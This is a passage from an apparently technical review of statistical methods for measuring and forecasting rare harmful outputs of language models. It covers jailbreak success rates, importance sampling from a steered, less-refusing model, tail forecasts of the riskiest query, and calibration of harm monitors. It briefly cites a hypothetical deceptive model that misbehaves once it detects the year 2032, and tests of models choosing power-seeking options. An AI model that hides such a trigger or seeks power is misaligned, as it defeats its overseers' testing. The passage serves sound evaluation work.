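When testers have chosen which kinds of request to test, the population rate has to be calculated by multiplying each kind's failure rate by its share of traffic and adding the results. For example, if one query in 100,000 is a harmful request combined with a particular attack, and the attack succeeds between 5% and 80% of the time, these queries produce between 0.5 and 8 harmful answers per million queries overall. The rest of the traffic may produce more, even if its failure rate is far lower.

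NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's February 2026 guidance, draws a related distinction between two measures of capability. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations, and the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. They don't account for testers deliberately picking the questions most likely to cause failure.

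### The typical prompt and the average prompt

Even with a representative set of prompts, an analyst who reports the rate for the median prompt can understate the population rate. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and the median prompt has a probability of one in a million. Because the outcome is rare, the average probability is about 7.4 times the median (exp(2²/2)).

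The average risk is so much higher than the median because a few prompts cause much of the harm. Half of all harmful answers would come from the riskiest 2.3% of prompts, each at least 55 times as risky as the median. A random set of 30 prompts has an even chance of including none of these.

A mixed model is a regression in which each prompt has its own intercept, β₀ + u, with u drawn from a normal distribution. Converting β₀ alone into a probability gives the rate for the median prompt, which is easy to mistake for the population rate. To get the population rate, the analyst has to average the probabilities over the distribution of u. Switching from a logit to a cloglog link wouldn't help, because for rare outcomes the ratio of the population rate to the median prompt's rate is the same under both links.

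Leaving the variation between prompts out of the model makes the extrapolated rate too high. If every prompt follows a logit curve with a slope of 1, and the intercepts have a standard deviation of 2, the average curve has a slope of about 0.65 in the middle and approaches a slope of 1 only when the probabilities are very small. Suppose an analyst fits a plain logit to the middle of this curve and extends it to where the median prompt has log-odds of −10. The extended curve gives a rate of about 15 in 10,000, which is 4.6 times the true average of about 3.3 in 10,000.

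The standard deviation of 2 is an illustration, but data from attacked models suggest that values close to it can occur. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, repeatedly tested harmful requests on five open models while adding random perturbations to the input. The fitted standard deviation of the log success rate ranged from 0.32 to 1.89. For rare outcomes, where log-rates and log-odds are almost the same, a standard deviation of 0.32 would make the average 5% higher than the median, and one of 1.89 would make it six times the median.

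The outcomes in Biroli's experiments were not rare. Fitted success rates for the median prompt ranged from roughly 1% to 49%. The prompts were also all harmful requests. Ordinary traffic includes harmless requests too, so its prompts probably vary more.

### One common rate for every prompt

Assuming that every prompt has the same failure rate produces a different error. Suppose 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the average rate is 1 in 1,000. If every prompt had that rate, 63% of them (1 − 0.999^1,000) would fail at least once in 1,000 tries, but the true share is 1%.

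For a given average rate, variation between prompts can only reduce the share that fail at least once, because extra risk adds little to that chance for a prompt that already fails often. The expected number of harmful answers stays the same, at one per 1,000 tries in this example. Assuming equal rates therefore overstates how many prompts are vulnerable and understates how vulnerable the worst ones are.

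Results from Angell and colleagues show that assuming the same rate of harmful answers for every request can be badly wrong. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A shared rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 would explain that figure, but at that rate, answering each request once would very likely produce no harmful answers. In a separate run with one answer per request, the model answered about five requests harmfully. The comparison is rough because that run always took the most likely next word instead of sampling, but five is more than 100 times the number the shared rate predicts.

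### Models that let prompts differ

Hierarchical models avoid both extremes by estimating the variation between prompts from the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these models to AI evaluations. Its standard model for pass/fail results uses a binomial likelihood and a logit link, with answers nested within questions and questions within subject areas. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it furthest when the group has few data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods ignoring this structure gave biased estimates of performance, but that hierarchical regressions are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

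*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) applies such a model to attacks on systems that accept more than one type of input. It uses a logit link, with a separate intercept for each of 363 test items and 18 human raters. Any output rated above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack, so without the rater intercepts, a prompt that happened to get strict raters would look more dangerous than it was.

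Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, goes a step further by letting prompts differ in how sharply they separate safe models from unsafe ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted it to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. The probability that a model passes an item is

1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

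where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. This is a logit link in which each item has its own slope. A simpler version with equal slopes fitted significantly worse on all eight benchmarks, and within each benchmark the slopes varied by roughly a factor of ten. An analyst who gives prompts different intercepts but a common slope may therefore still extrapolate badly to a much safer model.

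Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried adding a "slip" parameter, which lets even a very able model fail an item occasionally. By their main criteria, it didn't improve the fit on any benchmark. This is weak evidence about rare failures, because they collected only one answer from each model on each item. If the chance of a slip were 1 in 10,000, an item given to 192 models would produce 0.02 slips on average. All the versions they compared were also built on a logistic curve, so the comparison doesn't test the link function. They removed items on which every model got the same result, which makes sense for ranking models but would distort an estimate of the overall failure rate.

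When each prompt has many answers, an analyst can model the probabilities directly without a link function. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate distribution of the refusal rate for each of 100 harmful prompts given to GPT-4o mini. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, a weakness that would not show in the average refusal rate.

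Estimating each prompt's failure rate separately works less well when failures are very rare. With a flat prior, 50 refusals in a row still give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 52, or 1.9%. If the true rate were one in a million for every prompt, averaging such estimates would overstate it almost 20,000-fold, however many prompts there were. Pooling information across prompts reduces this problem.

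Feng and colleagues pool across prompts, using a beta-binomial model in which the queries' success rates follow a Beta distribution. They tested three attack methods on two models with two judges, using 159 harmful queries. From 100 tries per query, they predicted the share of queries on which the attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each query's observed rate as its true rate, had a mean error of 12.04 points and predicted too low a share in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. That method treats a query with no successes in 100 tries as completely safe, but a query with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

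Under the beta-binomial model, the share of queries for which all N attack attempts fail becomes proportional to N^(−α) as N grows, where α is a parameter of the Beta distribution. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts divides that share by about 2.5. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values are specific to the chosen queries, attack, model and judge, so a different mix of queries could change every forecast.

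Biroli finds that a log-normal distribution describes the rates better than a Beta distribution. The two can look similar among prompts that fail fairly often, but the log-normal has fewer prompts that almost never fail. The share of prompts that haven't failed after N tries therefore eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. If Biroli is right, a Beta model will understate the share of prompts that fail at least once in a very large number of tries. The forecasts by Feng and colleagues were slightly too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, which fits this explanation but is too little evidence to confirm it.

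## How are rare harmful outputs measured and forecast?

Researchers measure how often a query produces a harmful answer by sampling thousands of answers to it, or by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. They forecast how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment will be by extending the trend among the riskiest queries in a test. Forecasts from curves fitted to all the test queries tend to be too low, but this error comes from an assumption about how risk varies between queries, so it isn't evidence against the logit link.

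### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of their 313 harmful requests, without adding any attacks. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with one answer per request to 74.0% with 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% share as Llama-3.1-8B with one answer, but a lower share, 63.9%, with 10,000.

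Judging errors could inflate these figures, because every request had 10,000 chances to trigger a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, 17.9% of requests were flagged, so if the false-alarm rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, though the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

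Even 10,000 answers give imprecise estimates of small probabilities. If ten of them are harmful, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Finding no harmful answers would still be consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling needs fewer answers. The analyst samples k answers, x₁ to xₖ, from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, and gives each harmful answer a weight that undoes the change:

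estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, f(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer to the query, and g(xᵢ) is the probability that the second model does. The analyst can calculate f(xᵢ) and g(xᵢ) by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the answer's successive tokens, which are words or parts of words.

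Suppose a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model, and a less safe model answers it harmfully 20% of the time. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the less safe model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe model would contain about 100 harmful ones, giving an estimate of (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

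Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it generates text. They find the direction in that activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it so that the model refuses less often. If the two models differ too much, the weights become very uneven and the estimate unreliable. To limit the difference, the researchers blend the two models' next-token probabilities, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

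The estimate is unbiased if the less safe model can give every harmful answer that the original can, but it can still be too low in most samples. In the example, suppose that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the less safe model gives only once in 10,000 tries. About 95% of samples of 500 answers would include none of that kind, and the estimate would be roughly half the true probability. Most of the other samples would include one such answer, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate would be about ten times too high.

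In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 answers matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out queries for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is at much lower probabilities. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only fairly small models answering single queries without extended reasoning.

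### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues used these estimates to show that rewording a request can shift its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude. They asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request for help demeaning someone, Phi-4's estimated probability was 1 in 200 billion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest rewording.

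The exact size of that change is doubtful, because an estimate of 1 in 200 billion is too small to check by direct sampling, and picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. But direct sampling confirms that rewording has a large effect. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. A test that uses one wording per request could therefore miss most of a request's risk.

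### Other ways to reach rare outputs

Earlier work studied rare inputs rather than rare answers to one input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used small models that always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. It estimated how often a random input would produce one particular token. The true rates were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000.

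Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, did better than extrapolation from the model's internal activity. One extrapolation method fitted a normal distribution to the model's internal scores for possible next tokens, and did barely better than guessing the same probability every time. These scores, called logits, are unrelated to the choice of link function in a regression.

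Hilton (2025) nevertheless argued in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods examining a model's internals are more promising in the long run. His example was a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who only sample inputs might never find one that triggers the change.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, physicists at the University of Nottingham adapted a method from molecular simulation to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They sampled stories with probabilities proportional to e^(−λφ) times the model's own, where φ is a story's readability score and λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. To do this, they repeatedly cut a story at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a fixed rule.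 They then combined runs with different values of λ and reweighted them to recover the original distribution.

With about 400 million generated tokens, this method reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could with the same number. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some estimates for the rarest outcomes by nearly their full size, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The experiments didn't measure harm, which would be harder to study this way because a yes/no label gives no guidance until a harmful answer appears. A readability score gives guidance throughout the search, since it shows which of two stories is closer to the target.

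A related approach estimates the small probability of a rare outcome as the product of several larger probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep the top tenth three times and 30 of the last 100 prompts then reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

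Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models give extremely long answers. The method needs only prompts and responses, so they could apply it to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they used random prompts, which don't resemble ordinary traffic, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often such answers occur in deployment.

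*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar series of steps and distinguishes the method from a search for failures. A search can find a bad prompt without measuring how likely anyone is to use it.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A deployment contains far more queries than a test, so its riskiest query will probably be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and use this as their estimate of the highest among n queries. They assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their method has five steps:

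1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability p to a score, z = −log(−log p). This is the formula of the log-log link, but here it only changes the scale.
2. Rank the m test queries by score, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries score higher than the i-th highest.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share, log S, against z for the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line, log S = az + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
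4. Find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n.
5. Convert that score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−z)).

In step 4, setting S = 1/n gives −log n = az + b, so

z = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues give the formula as −(log n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct formula.

The straight line comes from the upper tail of the Gumbel distribution, where log S is almost exactly linear. Jones and colleagues also draw an analogy with training, where a model's average log loss falls as a power of the compute used. They argue that searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. This makes the line plausible but doesn't prove that real elicitation probabilities follow it.

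### A worked example

Suppose a test has 999 queries whose ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in a million.

| Rank in the test | Elicitation probability p | Score z | Estimated share above, S | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | 10 in 1,000 | −4.61 |
| 1st | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.91 |

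The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so z = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41. The forecast is p = exp(−exp(1.41)), or 1.7%. With the wrong sign on b, the formula would give 99.6%.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides log p by 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of p is therefore −6 for one query in 100, −4 for one in 1,000, −2.67 for one in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000, where p is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

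Even if the line is exactly right, the riskiest query varies from one deployment to the next. In this example, the highest of 100,000 elicitation probabilities would fall between 0.7% and 8.8% in nine deployments out of ten. The forecast also depends heavily on the test's riskiest query. If that query's elicitation probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast from the least-squares line would be 14%.

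If the same line continued to ever rarer queries, the population rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all queries, would be about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of it would come from queries riskier than the riskiest one in the test. The average over the 999 test queries would be about 0.17 in a million. As with the raw event rates discussed earlier, most tests would underestimate the population rate, although the average over many tests would be right.

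### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. For four models, they used results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries and calculated its expected maximum. They call this the log-normal method, because it gives −log p a log-normal distribution. The table also includes their forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%, when too few test queries did to measure this directly.

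| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low for the riskiest query | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share above a threshold, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Of the forecasts from the straight line, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

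Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 lowered the straight-line method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, and the log-normal method's by only 0.08. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the log-normal curve, but the curve can still have the wrong tail.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model. On individual questions, the forecast from the straight line fitted to the top scores was too low 24% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for the log-normal method. When they combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods had similar errors, so fitting only the top scores isn't always an improvement.

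### What the log-normal comparison shows

The log-normal method estimates the mean and standard deviation of the scores almost entirely from ordinary queries. The shape of the normal distribution then determines the probability for the riskiest query in 100,000. If the real scores have a heavier upper tail, the forecast will be too low even though the curve describes most queries well.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, because the methods differ in both the data they use and the shape they assume. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that extreme value theory puts normal and log-normal tails in the same class as the exponential tail behind the straight line. The theory therefore gives no reason to rule out the log-normal method in advance. The results show only that forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores were usually too low for these queries.

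They also don't test the logit, because both methods start from elicitation probabilities that the researchers have already calculated, and neither uses predictors or yes/no outcomes. The closest logistic counterpart is a mixed model, which assumes that the log-odds, rather than the scores z, are normally distributed across queries, and this change makes a large difference.

Suppose the median query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and a query one standard deviation above it has a probability of one in 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 then has a probability of 0.17% if z is normally distributed, and 1.8% if the log-odds are. The logistic model's forecast is about ten times as high, so the low forecasts from the log-normal method are not evidence about whether logistic forecasts would also be too low.

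### What can go wrong with the straight line

Ten is a small number of points, and the elicitation probabilities can be hard to measure. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a model can calculate these in a single pass. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence is lower than the total probability of a harmful answer.

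They also ran a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring useful harmful answers. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per topic and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in each answer. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the riskiest query in the test would remain the riskiest. Many of these probabilities were large, which left less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

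Repeated sampling can push forecasts upward. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst samples 100 answers to each. By chance, about five queries will produce two or more harmful answers, so their estimated probabilities will be at least 2%. The rest of the ten highest estimates will be 1%. A line fitted to those ten estimates would therefore rely on values at least ten times too high. Importance sampling could reduce this problem by measuring small probabilities more precisely.

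Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts. One is random noise in the top scores, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line is fitted to ten points. Another is curvature in the tail, which can make forecasts too high or too low. A third makes forecasts too low because the test lacks a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. For example, a type of attack that makes up 1 query in 5,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000 queries, but would appear about 18 times in 90,000 queries.

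Their experiments show that forecasts can be too low for real queries. They took prompts labeled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

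These results differ from those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low. The difference may arise because Jones and colleagues generated their queries by giving a language model one set of instructions, whereas real prompts probably include more rare types.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that a straight line predicts its riskiest queries more accurately. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

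Neither group solves the problem of queries that change after release. Jones and colleagues assume that queries stay the same, but users find new applications and attackers adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum can train for such a shift only if they already have samples of the new queries. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion remains untested.

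### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues also forecast the riskiest of a set of unseen queries, but without assuming a shape for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The chance that all of n independent queries are at or below τ is F(τ)^n, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is

1 − F(τ)^n.

One study estimated F(τ) by counting test queries. It used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests as the test and treated the other 70% as the deployment, and its forecasts closely matched the results.

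This works well for thresholds that several test queries exceed, but above the highest test value the estimated F(τ) is 1, so the forecast chance of a riskier query is zero. Yet with a random split, the riskiest of all the queries has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set. The split also puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the deployment queries more similar to the test queries than entirely new requests would be.

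### Two uses of extreme value theory

The GEV link and the straight-line forecast both come from extreme value theory. The link uses the theory to model the noise behind a single yes/no outcome, while the forecast uses it to model the largest of many elicitation probabilities, whatever process produced them.

The theory behind the forecast follows from the formula for n independent queries. If a share S(z) of queries score above z, the chance that none of n queries does is (1 − S(z))^n. When S(z) is small, this is approximately exp(−nS(z)). Putting in the fitted line, log S = az + b, gives

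P(highest score ≤ z) ≈ exp(−e^(log n + az + b)).

This is a Gumbel distribution that shifts upward as n grows. The derivation requires many queries drawn independently from one population and a tail that follows the line. It requires no assumption about how a query's topic or wording determines its elicitation probability.

The response curve can be exactly logistic even when the riskiest queries follow extreme value theory. If each query's log-odds of a harmful answer are a weighted sum of predictors, the logit is the correct link. If that sum is also normally distributed across queries, the highest log-odds among a very large number of queries approximately follow a Gumbel distribution, which is the limiting form for the largest of many normal values.

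When harmful outputs are rare, a small test will probably miss the riskiest queries, which is a good reason to study the largest values. Rarity doesn't justify using a GEV link, though, because an outcome can be rare under any link.

### A forecast in which the link matters

Some forecasts extend a response curve. A forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, describes a method that blends a model with another so that failures become common, measures the failure rate at several blends, and extrapolates to the blend at which failures are rare. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in the blending parameter, α. According to the post, this relation is empirical, applies to rates below 50%, and may not hold in other settings.

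The choice of curve affects the answer here. Suppose failure rates are 40% at one value of α and 4% one step further on. After two more equal steps, a straight line in log p gives 400 failures per million, a cloglog gives 261, and a logit gives 163. If the post's relation is right, the logit understates the rate by a factor of about 2.5, and if the logit is right, the post's method overstates it by the same factor. As in the earlier comparison of the logit and the cloglog, the disagreement would almost disappear if the analyst started from rates of 1% and 0.1%.

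## Does logistic calibration of a monitor's scores understate harm in real use?

Logistic calibration converts a monitor's scores into probabilities of harm, and it can understate or overstate the total number of harmful outputs. The total is usually about right if an analyst fits the calibration to a random sample of real traffic. If the analyst fits it only to high-scoring outputs, the estimate for all other outputs is an extrapolation. Developers' published rates mostly come from counting a judge's labels, so the judge's mistakes matter more for those rates than the shape of a calibration curve.

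### When a logistic curve is exact

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a typical monitor. It scores users' requests and an assistant's answers in 14 categories of harm, and a team sets the threshold for review according to how many false alarms it can afford. To turn such a score, s, into a probability, logistic calibration uses

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))).

The analyst estimates a and b by maximum likelihood from labelled outputs, as in any logistic regression with one predictor.

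The curve is exact if the scores of harmful and harmless outputs both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Let the means be μ₁ for harmful outputs and μ₀ for harmless ones, let the variance be σ², and let π be the share of outputs that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of harm at score s are the overall log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. With equal variances, the s² terms in the densities cancel, leaving

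log(p/(1−p)) = log(π/(1−π)) + (μ₁ − μ₀)s/σ² − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²).

This is a straight line in s, with slope a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ². *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) connects it to linear discriminant analysis, an older classification method that makes the same assumption.

If the variances differ, the s² terms remain and the line becomes a parabola. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores have a mean of 3. The monitor flags every output that scores above 3, which catches half of the harmful outputs. An analyst finds the true probabilities of harm at scores of 3 and 4, draws a logistic curve through them, and extends it to the unflagged outputs.

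| Standard deviation of harmful scores | Unflagged harmful outputs per million, true | Estimate from the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50 | 27 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 94 |

The logistic curve understates the unflagged harm when harmful scores are more spread out than harmless ones, and overstates it when they are less spread out. The first seems more likely, because a classifier will recognise some kinds of harm easily and miss others almost completely. But that is a guess about monitors in general, and individual monitors could differ.

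Fitting the curve to a random sample of all outputs would correct the estimated total of harmful outputs, because a logit with a constant term predicts the same total as its sample contains. But the sample would have to be very large to include many harmful outputs.

### Scores that are already probabilities

Many classifiers give scores between 0 and 1, and *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) calls the normal assumption unreasonable for such scores. The lowest probability a logistic curve can give them is its value at a score of zero. Suppose the scores are already correct, so that a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of harm and a score of 0.01 means 1%. A logistic curve through those two points gives 0.91% at a score of zero. An output with a correct score of one in a million would also get about 0.91%, which is about 9,000 times its true chance of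 harm.

Replacing the score s with its log-odds, log(s/(1−s)), removes the floor. Some papers, including *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), call this version Platt scaling too, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which curve an analyst fitted.

Beta calibration is more flexible. It assumes that the scores in each class follow a Beta distribution, which leads to

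log(p/(1−p)) = a log s − b log(1−s) + c,

where a and b can't be negative. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the scores stay as they are, so beta calibration can leave a well-calibrated classifier alone. Setting a = b gives the log-odds version of Platt scaling. Setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling, which can't shift all the log-odds by the same amount and so can't correct a classifier trained on an artificially high share of harmful examples.

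Silva Filho and colleagues describe beta calibration as a logistic regression with two predictors, log s and log(1−s), where s is the score. It keeps the logit link and changes only the predictors. With a single score, changing the link can have exactly the same effect as rescaling the score, because a cloglog curve in s is also a logit curve in some other function of s. So if a logistic curve fits a monitor's scores badly, the analyst can't tell whether the link or the scale of the score is wrong, and can improve the fit by changing either.

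When s is small, log(1−s) is close to zero and the odds of harm are about e^c × s^a, so the estimates for the safest-looking outputs depend heavily on a. Suppose the curve is right at a score of 0.1. At a score of 0.00001, an error of 0.1 in a changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5, and an error of 0.3 by a factor of 16. Errors of this size are likely with only a handful of harmful examples.

### Isotonic regression

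Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the labelled outputs from lowest to highest score and starts with each output's label, 0 or 1, as its estimate. Whenever an output or group has a higher estimate than the next, the algorithm merges them and uses the average of their labels as the new estimate, repeating this until the estimates never decrease. If ten outputs in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the first three get an estimate of 0, the next three 1/3, the next two 1/2 and the last two 1. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) points out that this amounts to grouping the outputs into bins whose boundaries depend on the data.

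The method can follow any rising curve, but it assigns a probability of exactly zero to every output that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful example. Logistic and beta calibration instead extend a curve down from higher scores, so they give these outputs a probability above zero, but that probability depends on the curve's assumed shape.

### A billion messages

Suppose a service handles a billion messages and its monitor flags 0.1% of them, or one million. If 20% of the flagged messages are harmful, that is 200,000 harmful messages. The other 999 million add about 10,000 if their rate of harm is 1 in 100,000, and about 100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The total is about 210,000 or 300,000, depending on a rate that we can't estimate from the flagged messages.

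A random sample of 1,000 flagged messages would give an estimate of the 200,000 harmful flagged messages with a standard error of about 13,000. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would probably contain no harmful ones, whether the rate of harm was about 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. Even a sample of 100,000 would contain only about one harmful message at the lower rate and ten at the higher. An analyst who labelled 10,000 unflagged messages, found no harmful ones and used isotonic regression would estimate that no unflagged messages were harmful. But the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 3 in 10,000, which would allow for about 300,000 harmful messages among all the unflagged ones.

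The estimated number of harmful messages also depends on how the scores are added up. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) distinguishes counting the items whose probability is above 50% from summing calibrated probabilities. If one million flagged messages each have a 20% chance of being harmful, counting gives an estimate of zero harmful messages and summing gives 200,000.

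*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) tested sums of logistically calibrated probabilities on simulated data, with up to 200 labels from each of ten score bands. In one simulation, 20% of 20,000 items were positive. The uncalibrated scores gave an estimate of 39.7%, and the calibrated scores gave 20.4%. In another, the true share was 23.1%, and the calibrated estimate was 24.1%, with an interval of 23.6% to 24.7% that excluded the true share. Taking similar numbers of labels from every band covers the range of scores well, but it makes the sample unlike the population, so a logistic fit to the sample need not reproduce the population total. An error of one percentage point is small relative to a true share of 23%, but it would be 100 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

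A calibration curve can also go out of date. Suppose 20 of every 100 messages at a certain score are harmful. If harmful messages become twice as common but look the same as before, there will be 40 harmful messages at that score for every 80 harmless ones. The old curve still gives each message a 20% chance of being harmful, so it predicts 24 harmful messages instead of 40. A mixture model, the alternative in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, handles this case correctly. It assumes that harmful and harmless items each keep their old distribution of scores, and estimates what mix of the two would produce the new scores. That assumption fails if new kinds of harm appear, and the failure can only be detected with fresh labels.

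### Using scores only to choose the sample

An analyst can use the scores only to choose which items to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The system is more likely to sample items with many views and high risk scores. It then weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

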